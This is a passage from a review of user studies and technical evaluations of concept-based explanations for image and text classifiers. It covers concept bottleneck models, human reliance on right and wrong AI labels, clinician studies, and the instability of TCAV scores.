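| Model right | ≈78% | ≈88% | ≈87% | ≈88% |
| Model wrong | ≈66% | 55% | 68% | ≈63% |
| **Sparrows, all ten** | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Model wrong | ≈69% | ≈55% | ≈52% | 60% |

The figures marked ≈ follow from the published averages and regression estimates and could be off by a few points.

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none. For sparrows, they did better with either kind of concept display, but not with the label alone. In direct comparisons, however, people with concepts did not do significantly better overall than people with only the label in either experiment, whether or not they could click on the boxes.

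Unaided people scored below the model's 80% accuracy on both tasks, so they would have done better by copying it. People shown only the label scored within a point of 80%. Those shown concepts scored 2 or 3 points above 80%, more than either unaided people or the model alone. Bogani and colleagues did not test the difference between this group and the model. With about 86 people per group and ten answers each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points if all the answers were independent. Answers from the same person or about the same bird are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger and the advantage over copying the model may be due to chance.

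### What happened when the model was wrong

Because there are only two possible answers, the rows for wrong labels show how often people caught the model's errors. These rows include the best result for concepts in either experiment. When the model mislabeled an email, people who saw the email's concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label ($p=0.047$).

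But unaided people also got about two thirds of those emails right. People who saw only the label did worse, though the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding the concepts brought accuracy back to roughly the unaided level. People who saw the same concepts with clickable boxes did not do significantly better on these emails than people who saw only the label.

The result also didn't carry over to the sparrows. Unaided people correctly identified about 69% of the birds that the model got wrong. People who saw the model's label identified about 55%, and those shown concepts did no better. People who could click on the boxes got 60% right. None of these differences was significant after correction, since each person saw only two wrong labels. Support still raised people's overall accuracy because they followed the model when it was right, and it was right four times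 as often as it was wrong.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs work best when the concepts are objective and easy to identify. The overall results for sparrows fit that conclusion, but people got significantly better at catching errors only with the emails, whose concepts were more subjective. Two of the researchers initially agreed on only 74% of the email concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

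People with concepts may also have done well on the sparrows because they had been taught how to tell the species apart. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species before starting, but only the two concept groups also received a short guide to which features suggest which species, for instance that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. The guide included pictures showing where on the bird to look. People could have used it to identify the birds without paying attention to the blue and grey boxes. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a group that received the guide and the model's label but never saw which concepts the model had detected.

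The exclusions were also uneven in the sparrow experiment, where 130 of the 196 people who failed an attention check were in the group without support, possibly because they weren't used to looking for text next to the pictures. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the unaided score of 73% may be too high. To fill the group, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

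### How people used the boxes

More than a third of the people who could click on the boxes never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). The average number of clicks, counting these people, was 6.9 over ten emails and 9.6 over ten sparrows.

They mostly clicked in sensible places. With the sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. With the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But the model gets most concepts right, so even a low rate of unnecessary changes matters. If $e$ is the share of concepts that the model gets wrong, $q$ the share of those that a person changes, and $u$ the share of right concepts that the person changes, then the share of wrong concepts after editing is

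$$e'=e(1-q)+(1-e)u.$$

Koh and colleagues' program had $q=1$ and $u=0$, so it removed every error it looked for. Suppose a model gets one concept in six wrong, or 16.7%. With the rates for the sparrows, editing would lower this only to

$$0.167\times 0.67+0.833\times 0.05\approx 15.3\%,$$

and with the rates for the emails it would rise to about 20.5%. The real lists were probably better than this, because the rates also count changes that people made out of curiosity and then undid. The instructions explicitly invited them to explore.

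Correcting concepts can only help if wrong concepts caused the wrong label. The model classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly with its own concepts and 93% with the annotated ones, so correcting every concept would have raised its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. This may well be why people were no more accurate on emails where they had intervened (82%) than on the others (83%).

On the test sparrows, the annotated concepts raised the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The annotations were the same for every bird of a species, so the full list identifies the species, which makes the gain less impressive. Still, the gain shows that interventions had far more room to help. People were right about 88% of the sparrows when they had clicked on a box and 79% when they had not.

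The display also hid part of the calculation. The model gave every concept a value between −1 and 1, but the boxes showed only whether the concept counted as detected. A click set the value to the opposite extreme. For example, if "striped chest" has a weight of 1 and a value of −0.1, its box is grey and a click adds 1.1 to the score for Savannah sparrow. If the value is −0.9, the box is also grey, but a click adds 1.9. Two birds with identical boxes could therefore get different labels, and the same correction could flip one label but not the other. The instructions mentioned that identical boxes could lead to different labels, but people could not see which case applied.

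### Leaving out people who never clicked

Bogani and colleagues write in their abstract that CBMs can improve team accuracy beyond what people achieve with "non-interpretable AI support", meaning the label alone. For overall accuracy, this claim depends on one analysis of the sparrow experiment, which excluded the 30 people who never clicked on a box. Without them, average accuracy with clickable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than the 79% with the label alone ($p=0.049$).

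This result may reflect self-selection, since people who click may simply be more motivated or more observant. The averages imply that those who never clicked were right about 77% of the time, so excluding them raised the average of the group offered clickable concepts. The label-only group presumably included unmotivated people too, but nobody could identify and exclude them because they had no boxes to click. Comparing everyone offered clickable concepts with everyone who saw only the label avoids this problem, and that difference was not significant ($p=0.637$).

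Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding people who never clicked did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the exclusion did raise the estimate for emails. Before the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer were about 15% higher than for people who saw only the label, and afterward they were 41% higher. For sparrows, the difference rose from 39% to 89%. On the scale the statistical model uses, the change for emails was about two thirds as large as for sparrows, but it wasn't statistically significant.

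Motivation could also matter more for the sparrow task than for the email task. Someone who looks closely at an unfamiliar bird can learn a lot from its chest and throat, while most people already know how to read an email and may gain little from extra effort. If so, self-selection alone would produce a larger effect in the sparrow task.

A better argument for a real benefit is that people who clicked at least once were more accurate on the sparrows where they had clicked than on those where they had not, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. A general difference in motivation can't easily explain that. But people may have clicked mainly when they could see a bird's features well enough to be sure of a correction, and they would probably have identified those birds anyway. Researchers could settle the question by randomly choosing the birds for which the boxes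 respond to clicks.

Even if the improvement is real, it isn't clear that it comes from catching errors. Bogani and colleagues say that higher accuracy on the birds the model got wrong was the main reason for it. After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on those birds and from 89% to 91% on the others. Since the model was right about eight birds in ten, the contributions to the overall score are

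$$0.2\times 5=1.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 2=1.6\ \text{points},$$

so most of the increase came from birds that the model had labelled correctly. The comparison with the label-only group points the same way. It was significant for birds that the model got right ($p=0.031$) but not for those it got wrong. And the 65% is still no better than the roughly 69% that unaided people achieved on the same kind of bird.

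### Confidence and trust

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6. For emails, the level of support made no difference to confidence. For sparrows, people with clickable concepts were more confident than unaided people (median 4 versus 3), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label. Unaided people rated about one answer in ten as a pure guess, roughly twice as often as people with clickable concepts.

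Higher confidence is reasonable in people whose overall accuracy is 10 points higher. It would be a problem if they were also more confident on the birds that the model got wrong, where they were no more accurate than unaided people. The reported analyses combine all ten birds, so they don't show whether this happened.

Trust in the system, measured with eight questions, didn't differ significantly between the three groups with AI support. When the researchers again left out people who had never clicked, answers to one question differed in both experiments. Compared with people who had seen only the label, those who had used the boxes agreed less that the system could do the task better than a novice. Their median ratings on a seven-point scale were 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for sparrows.

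One result out of eight could easily be chance, but the same difference appearing twice on the same question is harder to dismiss. Bogani and colleagues suggest that using the concepts partly undermined trust. Distrust could also have led people to use the concepts, since people who doubt a system have more reason to check it. A lower rating may have been justified anyway, at least for the emails, where unaided people were right 76% of the time and the model 80%.

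### When a concept is wrong but the label is right

Someone who notices that the model got a concept wrong may reject its label even when the label is correct. Bogani and colleagues looked for this in the sparrow photographs that the model had labelled correctly, after checking by hand which concepts each one showed. They left out the emails because the emails' concepts were too subjective.

Among people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. A person who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time with one wrong concept and 82% with two. Among people who could change the concepts by clicking on the boxes, each additional wrong concept raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.21. The researchers suggest that wrong concepts lead people to reject correct labels, and that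 being able to correct the concepts may prevent this.

The evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 0.72 runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so a wrong concept could have done serious harm or helped slightly. Only the difference between the two groups was significant ($p=0.042$). The analysis covered 16 photographs with at most two wrong concepts each, and Bogani and colleagues describe it as exploratory and probably too small to detect the effect reliably. The explanation is plausible, because someone who can fix the concept and see that the label stays the same learns that the error didn't matter. Testing it would require an experiment in which researchers decide which concepts are wrong.

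This analysis covered only correct labels, so such an experiment should include wrong ones too. A visible mistake in the concepts is a useful warning only if it makes people more likely to reject a wrong label than a correct one.

Some apparent mistakes in the sparrow experiment may have come from the concept names. The model had learned "brown crown", which describes the colour of the top of the head, but participants saw it labelled "crested head" and defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. Participants who looked for a tuft were checking for something the model had never learned to detect.

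### Concepts that vision-language models supply

The sparrow model used CLIP, a vision-language model (a network trained on pictures together with text), to process the photographs, but it learned its six concepts from human annotations. Other CBMs use vision-language models both to process pictures and to supply the concept labels, so people don't have to annotate thousands of pictures by hand.

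In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested the concepts that such models learn, without involving users. They found that the automatic labels can differ noticeably from experts' labels, depending on the task. If these models get more concepts wrong, users will have more to correct, and participants in the sparrow experiment left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

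Some user studies don't ask participants to make a decision. In one at METU, a university in Ankara, participants see how two CBMs classify the same picture and judge which model's explanation better justifies its prediction. They consider, for example, whether the highlighted concepts are visible and whether the weights make sense.

A correction in any of these interfaces also affects only one picture, so the model may miss the stripes on the next sparrow too. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, let experts remove concepts that the model shouldn't use, then retrain it to rely on them less. With feedback from real experts and from programs, their method reduced the model's reliance on unwanted concepts more than earlier retraining methods did. The expert works on improving the model before anyone uses it, and must be able to tell which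 concepts don't belong.

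## Preferences, stated trust and appropriate reliance

Bogani and colleagues recorded both what people said about a concept bottleneck model and how they used it. Stated trust hardly changed when people saw the concepts. In many other studies of concept explanations, researchers only ask which explanation people like, whether it seems helpful, or how much they trust the model. These answers are useful because people are unlikely to read an explanation they dislike. But ratings can replace a count of right and wrong decisions only if people who like an explanation also use the model better.

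### What users of a bird app wanted

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics or a bit more, and five used, studied or worked with AI in their daily lives. The users' knowledge of birds varied just as much.

Each person saw three photographs with the app's real answers. One answer was right, one was a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake no person would make. The researchers added four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of concepts with numbers, and prototypes, which match boxed parts of the photograph to parts of other pictures of the species. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up the explanations and told participants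 they were not real. The interviews could therefore show what people wanted from an explanation, but not whether it would help them understand the app.

Most participants liked the concepts, mainly because birders also identify birds feature by feature and teach each other that way. One planned to check each concept and disbelieve the app if it reported red feathers that weren't in the photograph. People who saw the concepts in the sparrow experiment could have done the same, but they caught no more of the model's errors than those who saw only its label.

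Some of the mock-up's appeal had little to do with concepts. Three participants liked its final score because it showed how confident the app was. Eight participants had asked for a measure of confidence before they saw any mock-up, so a plain percentage might have pleased them just as much.

Birders found names such as "long beak" and "white body" too general, and several people couldn't interpret the numbers. One asked whether 1.7 was good. Four people found the format overwhelming or unattractive, including three of the seven people who knew least about AI.

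Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred prototypes, including six of those seven. Prototypes also divide a bird into parts, but they show where each part is in the user's own photograph. Here people's preferences agree with an experiment on performance, in which CRAFT's concepts helped people predict the husky classifier's output most when heatmaps showed where the concepts were.

Fourteen participants wanted to use the explanations to learn to identify birds themselves, seven to decide when to believe the app, four to take photographs that the app could handle better, and three to give its developers feedback. Among the seven participants who knew least about AI, four mentioned learning about birds and only one mentioned deciding when to believe the app. These counts come from open conversations, so participants may have wanted uses they didn't mention. But the counts suggest that many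 users would judge an explanation by how well it teaches them about birds.

An explanation that teaches people about birds well could eventually help them catch the app's errors, because spotting errors requires knowledge of birds. But two participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would make people believe the identification more firmly, and one pointed out that learners would then pick up false knowledge.

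*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) uses the same interviews to study trust in the app. The interviewers asked, for example, whether people would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to know the species of a sick bird. Unlike a general rating, a question like this ties trust to a particular decision, but people were still predicting their own behaviour.

### A tool that people found easy to use

*ConceptExplainer* presents a tool for people without expertise in deep learning. The tool maps 1,211 discovered concepts from 143 ImageNet classes, grouped by similarity. For each class, it lists the concepts in order of TCAV score and illustrates each with five image patches. A coloured grid beside the list shows how strongly each concept influenced the class score of individual photographs, and a tick or cross above each photograph shows whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

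Ten people, nine computer science graduate students and one data analyst, each tested the tool for about an hour and a half. None had expertise in deep learning or had heard of concept explanations, but they were probably far more comfortable with complicated software than most users of a bird app.

Participants had to say aloud which concepts of a class made sense, what two commonly confused classes had in common, and what the network had learned about seven kinds of vehicle. The researchers collected comments and usability ratings, but they didn't score the answers or compare the tool with anything else. Nearly everyone rated the tool easy to learn and easy to understand. These ratings are about the software, and someone can find a display easy to understand while drawing the wrong conclusions about the classifier.

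The comments are more informative than the ratings. A couple of participants noticed that photographs of tigers were labelled "tiger cat", which is a fault in the data. They might have found it as easily by looking through the photographs without concepts. Others had questions that the tool couldn't answer. One asked why the classifier mislabelled images in which the concepts strongly supported the right class, and another asked why it correctly labelled cabs when all the concepts seemed to count against that label. A user who can't resolve these contradictions will struggle to predict the classifier's errors from its concepts.

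The study supports the claim that computer science students liked the tool and could talk about what they saw. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that non-experts can use the tool to reason effectively about a model.

### Explaining medical concepts by analogy

Users of a bird app can see whether a beak is long, but medical concepts are harder to understand. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to explain them through comparisons with everyday life. For example, an explanation might say that a certain kind of streak is a definite sign of skin cancer, just as a beak is a definite sign of a bird.

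One hundred online workers first wrote 600 analogies for two easier tasks, judging whether a meal was high in calories and recognising types of room. Five people with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning then rated about half of the analogies. The factually correct ones averaged 3.2 out of 5 for helpfulness.

However, the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement on helpfulness was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. One analogy compared the rarity of lemons in high-calorie food to the irrelevance of hair for recognising a human. Its five helpfulness ratings were 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1. When people differ this much, an average rating is a poor guide to whether a particular person will find an analogy helpful.

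### The experiment with an imperfect skin-cancer classifier

He and colleagues then tested analogies with 280 other online workers, most of whom reported no knowledge of skin cancer. Each person judged whether the skin lesions in 14 photographs were malignant or benign. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's label and could change their answer. The AI labelled ten images correctly and four incorrectly, so always following it would have given 71% accuracy.

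One group saw only the label. A second also saw the relevant concepts, each marked as strong or moderate evidence. A third saw sentences explaining what each concept suggested, for instance that a type of streak was a sign of malignancy, so its absence pointed to a benign lesion. A fourth saw the same sentences with an analogy added, and a fifth could click to request the analogy. The concepts came from a classifier converted into a concept bottleneck model.

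Because people answered twice, the researchers could look separately at the cases in which a person and the AI initially disagreed. They calculated two shares for each participant:

$$\text{right advice followed}=\frac{\text{answers changed to the AI's label}}{\text{first answers that were wrong when the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{right answers kept}=\frac{\text{answers left unchanged}}{\text{first answers that were right when the AI was wrong}}$$

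Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both.

| What participants saw | People | Final accuracy | Right advice followed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 55 | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts with strength of evidence | 55 | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Concepts explained in sentences | 55 | 65% | 70% | 35% |
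| Sentences and analogies | 53 | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Sentences, analogies on request | 62 | 63% | 58% | 43% |

The analogies didn't help. People followed right advice most often when they saw sentences without analogies, and significantly more often than the groups that saw labels only, plain concepts or automatic analogies. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept right answers or in final accuracy.

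He and colleagues conclude that the sentences led to more appropriate reliance, but warn that the sentences may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI too much. The first conclusion is uncertain. People who saw the sentences and people who saw only the label ended up agreeing with the AI equally often, on 83% of the images. The group with sentences changed their answers more often when they disagreed with the AI, so they had presumably disagreed with it more to begin with. They had also seen an illustrated overview of the medical concepts before giving their first answers, which the label-only group had not. Their higher score for following correct advice may therefore reflect a different starting point, and their final accuracy was only two points higher.

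With all five groups combined, people's accuracy on the ten images that the AI labelled correctly rose from 56% to 80% after they saw its label. On the four that it got wrong, accuracy fell from 40% to 22%. Overall accuracy rose from 51%, close to guessing, to 63%. People without medical knowledge had little basis for rejecting a wrong label, and naming the medical concepts behind it didn't give them one. Many of those who found the explanations unhelpful said they lacked the knowledge to interpret them.

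All the groups that received explanations found the task more mentally demanding than the label-only group did, and took about one and a half to three minutes longer over the 14 images.

### Helpfulness went with trust, not with reliance

After the task, 62% of the participants who had seen explanations called them helpful to some degree. People who gave higher helpfulness ratings also reported more trust in the AI, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41 on the four trust scales. But neither the helpfulness ratings nor the ratings of the analogies correlated significantly with any measure of reliance.

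The study therefore found no correlation between ratings and appropriate reliance. With about 225 people, it would probably have detected a correlation of 0.2 or more, so a strong link is unlikely, though a weak one is possible. In their discussion, He and colleagues suggest that people who found the analogies unhelpful trusted the AI less and therefore relied on it less. Their data support the claim that these people trusted the AI less, but not the claim that they relied on it less as a result.

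Stated trust depended far more on the person than on the explanation. People's general tendency to trust automated systems, measured with the same questionnaire, accounted for 44% of the variation in trust in the AI, while the type of explanation accounted for 2%. Part of the 44% arises because people answer similar questions in similar ways. But people with this tendency also followed the AI's advice more when it was right and were less likely to keep their own right answers when it was wrong. A company that chose an explanation because it raised trust ratings could encourage both behaviours.

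### Ratings and diagnoses among clinicians

Doctors usually have no machine-learning training either, but they know the task and can check a medical concept for themselves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of all kinds. The studies had 861 participants in total, but about two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer. For each outcome, the table shows how many of the studies that measured it directly found a positive effect.

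| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Stated trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against accepting wrong labels | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The results look best for usefulness, which researchers mostly measured with ratings, and worst for protection against wrong labels, which they could measure only by testing what clinicians did when the AI was wrong. Six studies are too few to establish a typical effect, and the counts give a study of five doctors the same weight as one of 50. The small number also shows that most researchers never checked directly whether explanations made doctors more likely to accept a wrong label.

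Only six of the 51 studies tested concept explanations. In the largest, by Bashir and colleagues, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used concept explanations of fetal ultrasound scans, covering anatomical landmarks and image quality. They judged the explanations useful in about three quarters of cases. This is better evidence than a laboratory survey because it comes from clinical practice at several hospitals. But the result is a rating of usefulness, and Ud Din and colleagues list no measurement of diagnostic accuracy for this study.

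Hamm and colleagues did measure diagnosis, giving seven radiologists interactive concept explanations for prostate MRI scans. The review reports better understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring the scans. Two other studies, with ten participants each, tested saliency maps and related methods on prostate scans. Radiologists rated the explanations poorly in one study, and explanations did not improve lesion detection in the other. Ud Din and colleagues see this contrast as a sign that the type of explanation matters. It may well matter, but the studies differed in design, and none randomly assigned radiologists to one type or the other. With only seven radiologists, one or two unusually good readers could also change the average considerably.

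A third study, by Storås and colleagues, found that five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heatmaps. This sample is too small to infer much about what most specialists would choose.

The review's conclusions go further than this evidence allows. Ud Din and colleagues write that concept and example explanations support diagnosis without making doctors complacent. For concept explanations, they cite the ultrasound and gastroenterology studies, but according to their own table, neither study measured complacency. The review does include a relevant result, from a study of six clinicians by Gallée and colleagues. Seeing scores for individual medical attributes together with prototypes made the clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, whether these were right or wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this as a weakness of heatmaps and similar methods, but attribute scores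 are much closer to concept explanations than to heatmaps.

A sample of six clinicians is too small to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, in which twelve specialists given an editable list of concepts accepted about half of the model's wrong labels.

### When ratings and performance diverge

Larger studies of other explanations show that clinicians' opinions can differ from their performance. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. In another, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction.

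*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, none of which it describes as testing concept explanations. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect and two found mixed effects. In one of the mixed studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations.

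Explanations can also improve performance without changing how confident people say they are, so a study that asks only about confidence can miss the benefit. Another study in the same review gave 223 physicians advice on chest X-rays, with or without marks on the image as an explanation. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors who weren't radiologists, but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their diagnoses.

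Watching how people use a tool can reveal things that ratings and accuracy scores don't measure. In a study by Cai and colleagues, which Kim, Watkins and colleagues summarise, pathologists used an AI system that searches for similar medical images. They could refine the results with several tools, including one based on concepts. The researchers designed these tools to improve the search, but pathologists often used them to test the algorithm and to work out whether a mistake was the AI's or their own.

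This system searched for images rather than classifying them, so the result doesn't show that concepts help people judge a label. But it suggests that clinicians may want to experiment with a system as well as read its explanation. Some of Merlin's users had already experimented without any explanation from the app. They played it animal noises and their own bird impressions to find out when it would fail.

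## When the explanation misdescribes the classifier

Playing animal noises to an app shows how it actually responds, whereas an explanation of the app may be wrong.

Someone who follows an explanation perfectly will predict whatever label it implies. If $e(x)$ is that label for image $x$ and $g(x)$ is the label the model gives, this person's score at output prediction is

$$P(e(x)=g(x)),$$

which depends on the explanation and not on the person. If the two labels match for 60% of photographs, more careful reading won't raise the score above 60%. In their user study, Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this problem by showing only photographs for which the explanation and the classifier agreed. They also tested the explanations themselves, without participants.

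### One classifier, two sets of concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) as the probe dataset and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both times they used the linear model from their user study, which reproduces the classifier's labels from the objects in each picture. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four scenes.

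| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The linear model can only use concepts labelled in the probe dataset, and it learns their weights from that dataset's images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why only the Pascal explanation connects dogs with corn fields. Each explanation may describe the classifier's behaviour fairly well on its own probe dataset, but users have no reason to expect the same pattern in a new collection of photographs.

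The problem also occurs outside linear models. NetDissect, a method that names individual units of a network after the concepts they respond to, gave 60 of 123 units very different names when the dataset changed from ADE20k to Pascal. One unit's name changed from "pool table" to "horse". The units usually responded only weakly to the concept from the other dataset, which is evidence against both names being right, even though a unit can respond to several things.

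For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one per dataset, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors. The average was 0.078 (0.087 in the paper's table), so the two vectors for the same concept, such as "rock" or "box", were nearly perpendicular on average. Yet most of the CAVs separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well.

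This is possible because a network can represent a concept in several ways at once. Suppose two units both become active when a picture contains rocks. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each separate pictures of rocks from other pictures, although their cosine similarity is 0. If the gradient of a class score is $(0.5,-0.3)$, the directional derivative is 0.5 along the first vector and −0.3 along the second. Someone using the first vector would conclude that rocks raise the class score, while someone using the second would conclude that they lower it. Low similarity therefore removes the main reason to expect the TCAV scores to agree, though it doesn't prove that they will disagree.

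Some of the difference could come from sampling, since even two sets of pictures from the same dataset give slightly different CAVs. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, measure this by splitting each concept's pictures into separate sets and comparing the resulting CAVs. They mainly ask whether pictures from an image generator can replace real photographs in a probe dataset. If they can, users could test almost any concept without collecting photographs, but the researchers caution that generated pictures raise unresolved problems.

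Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. They admit this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the label "bedroom" by the presence of a bed seems to assume that the classifier can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing how well programs learn concepts with how well they learn classes.

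Their measure builds on average precision. A program scores every image for a concept, such as "toilet", and sorts the images from highest to lowest. At each image that really shows a toilet, the researchers calculate precision, the share of images up to that point that show one, and then average these values. Common concepts have an unfair advantage on this measure, so the normalised version treats every concept and class as equally frequent. If a program finds a share $R$ of the images with the concept and wrongly picks a share $F$ of the others, and the assumed frequency is $\pi$, then

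$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

A program that picks 80% of the images that show a bed and 5% of those that don't would have a precision of 94% if half of all images showed a bed. Its precision would fall to 4% if 1 in 365 did, the frequency Ramaswamy and colleagues used because the classifier has 365 scenes.

The concepts were much harder to learn than the classes. The median normalised average precision was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. These scores are not the percentage of objects recognised, and a random order would score about 0.3%. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five most important concepts in one explanation of it all scored lower, from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door.

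Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations may be incorrect, and call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct one. This is too strong if it means that a classifier can't use a concept that is harder to learn than the class, because several unreliable judgments can combine into a more reliable one. Suppose a classifier judges whether each of five bathroom fixtures is present and decides by majority. Each judgment is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If bathrooms contain all five fixtures and other rooms contain none, the classifier labels 84% of rooms correctly using only these concepts, although each is harder to learn than the class.

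The comparison also favours the classes. An entire network was trained to recognise the scenes, while only a linear model on top of a network trained for ImageNet was trained to recognise the concepts. A classifier could represent a concept in a form that a linear model can't detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues partly address this objection, since they found no significant difference when they used a network trained on scenes instead.

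Poor learnability is a problem for users even when the classifier uses the concept. Users apply the explanation to the objects they see, but the classifier may not have detected all of them. Someone who sees a bathtub and counts it towards "bathroom" will overestimate the score if the classifier has missed the bathtub.

A more direct test of whether a classifier uses a concept is to remove the concept from a picture. Astolfi and colleagues do this with an image editor. For example, they remove the grass around a golf ball and measure how far the classifier's probability for "golf ball" falls. This test can still mislead if the editor changes something else in the picture.

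### Why a TCAV score can stay unstable

TCAV compares concept pictures with random pictures, so each new random draw gives a slightly different CAV even when the concept pictures stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, and they found the same pattern in experiments with images, text and tables. But in many of these experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off.

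The TCAV score can change between runs because it counts how many derivatives are positive and ignores their size. Suppose stripes clearly raise the zebra score for 50 of 100 zebra photographs, with a derivative of about 0.3, and clearly lower it for 20, with a derivative of about −0.3. For the other 30, the true derivative is zero. A CAV is never exact, so one run might give those 30 a derivative of 0.001 and the next run −0.001. All 30 can switch together because they share the same CAV. The TCAV score is then 0.80 in the first run and 0.50 in the second.

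Using 100 times as many random pictures cuts the typical error to a tenth. The 30 derivatives are now 0.0001 or −0.0001, but the TCAV scores are still 0.80 and 0.50.

If the true derivative had been 0.0005 instead of zero, the extra pictures would have solved the problem. A typical error of 0.001 gives the wrong sign in about 31% of runs, while an error of 0.0001 almost never does. Derivatives of exactly zero are probably rare in real networks, and Wenkmann and Garreau used at most 300 random pictures per run, so some of the scores that seemed to level off might have become stable with many more pictures.

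For a stable score, they recommend averaging several runs, as Kim and colleagues did when they introduced TCAV. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In the example, 25 runs would give an average of about 0.65 with a standard error of 0.03. This average is repeatable but can easily mislead, because the TCAV score would also be 0.65 if stripes clearly raised the classifier's output for 65 of 100 photographs and clearly lowered it for the other 35.

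### What a smooth score repairs

Schnoor and colleagues replace the count of positive derivatives with a smooth score, α-TCAV. Let $S_i$ be the derivative for photograph $i$ and $\tau_i$ its standard deviation across repeated draws of the CAV. For $m$ photographs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score responds to the sign. A derivative far above zero counts as almost 1, one far below zero as almost 0, and one near zero as about a half. With a very large $\kappa$, this becomes the original TCAV score.

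Schnoor and colleagues suggest two values for $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, each photograph contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior reason to favour either sign. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average of $s$ separate runs and no more variance, but needs only one CAV.

In the zebra example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.001, so the 30 uncertain photographs are one standard deviation above or below zero. With $\kappa=1$, each counts as 0.84 or 0.16, and the score is

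$$0.50+0.30\times 0.84\approx 0.75\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.50+0.30\times 0.16\approx 0.55.$$

With the setting that matches five runs ($\kappa=0.5$), the scores are 0.71 and 0.59. Both gaps are much smaller than the original gap between 0.80 and 0.50. But for photographs with a true derivative of zero, using more random pictures still doesn't close the gap, because $\tau_i$ shrinks along with the error.

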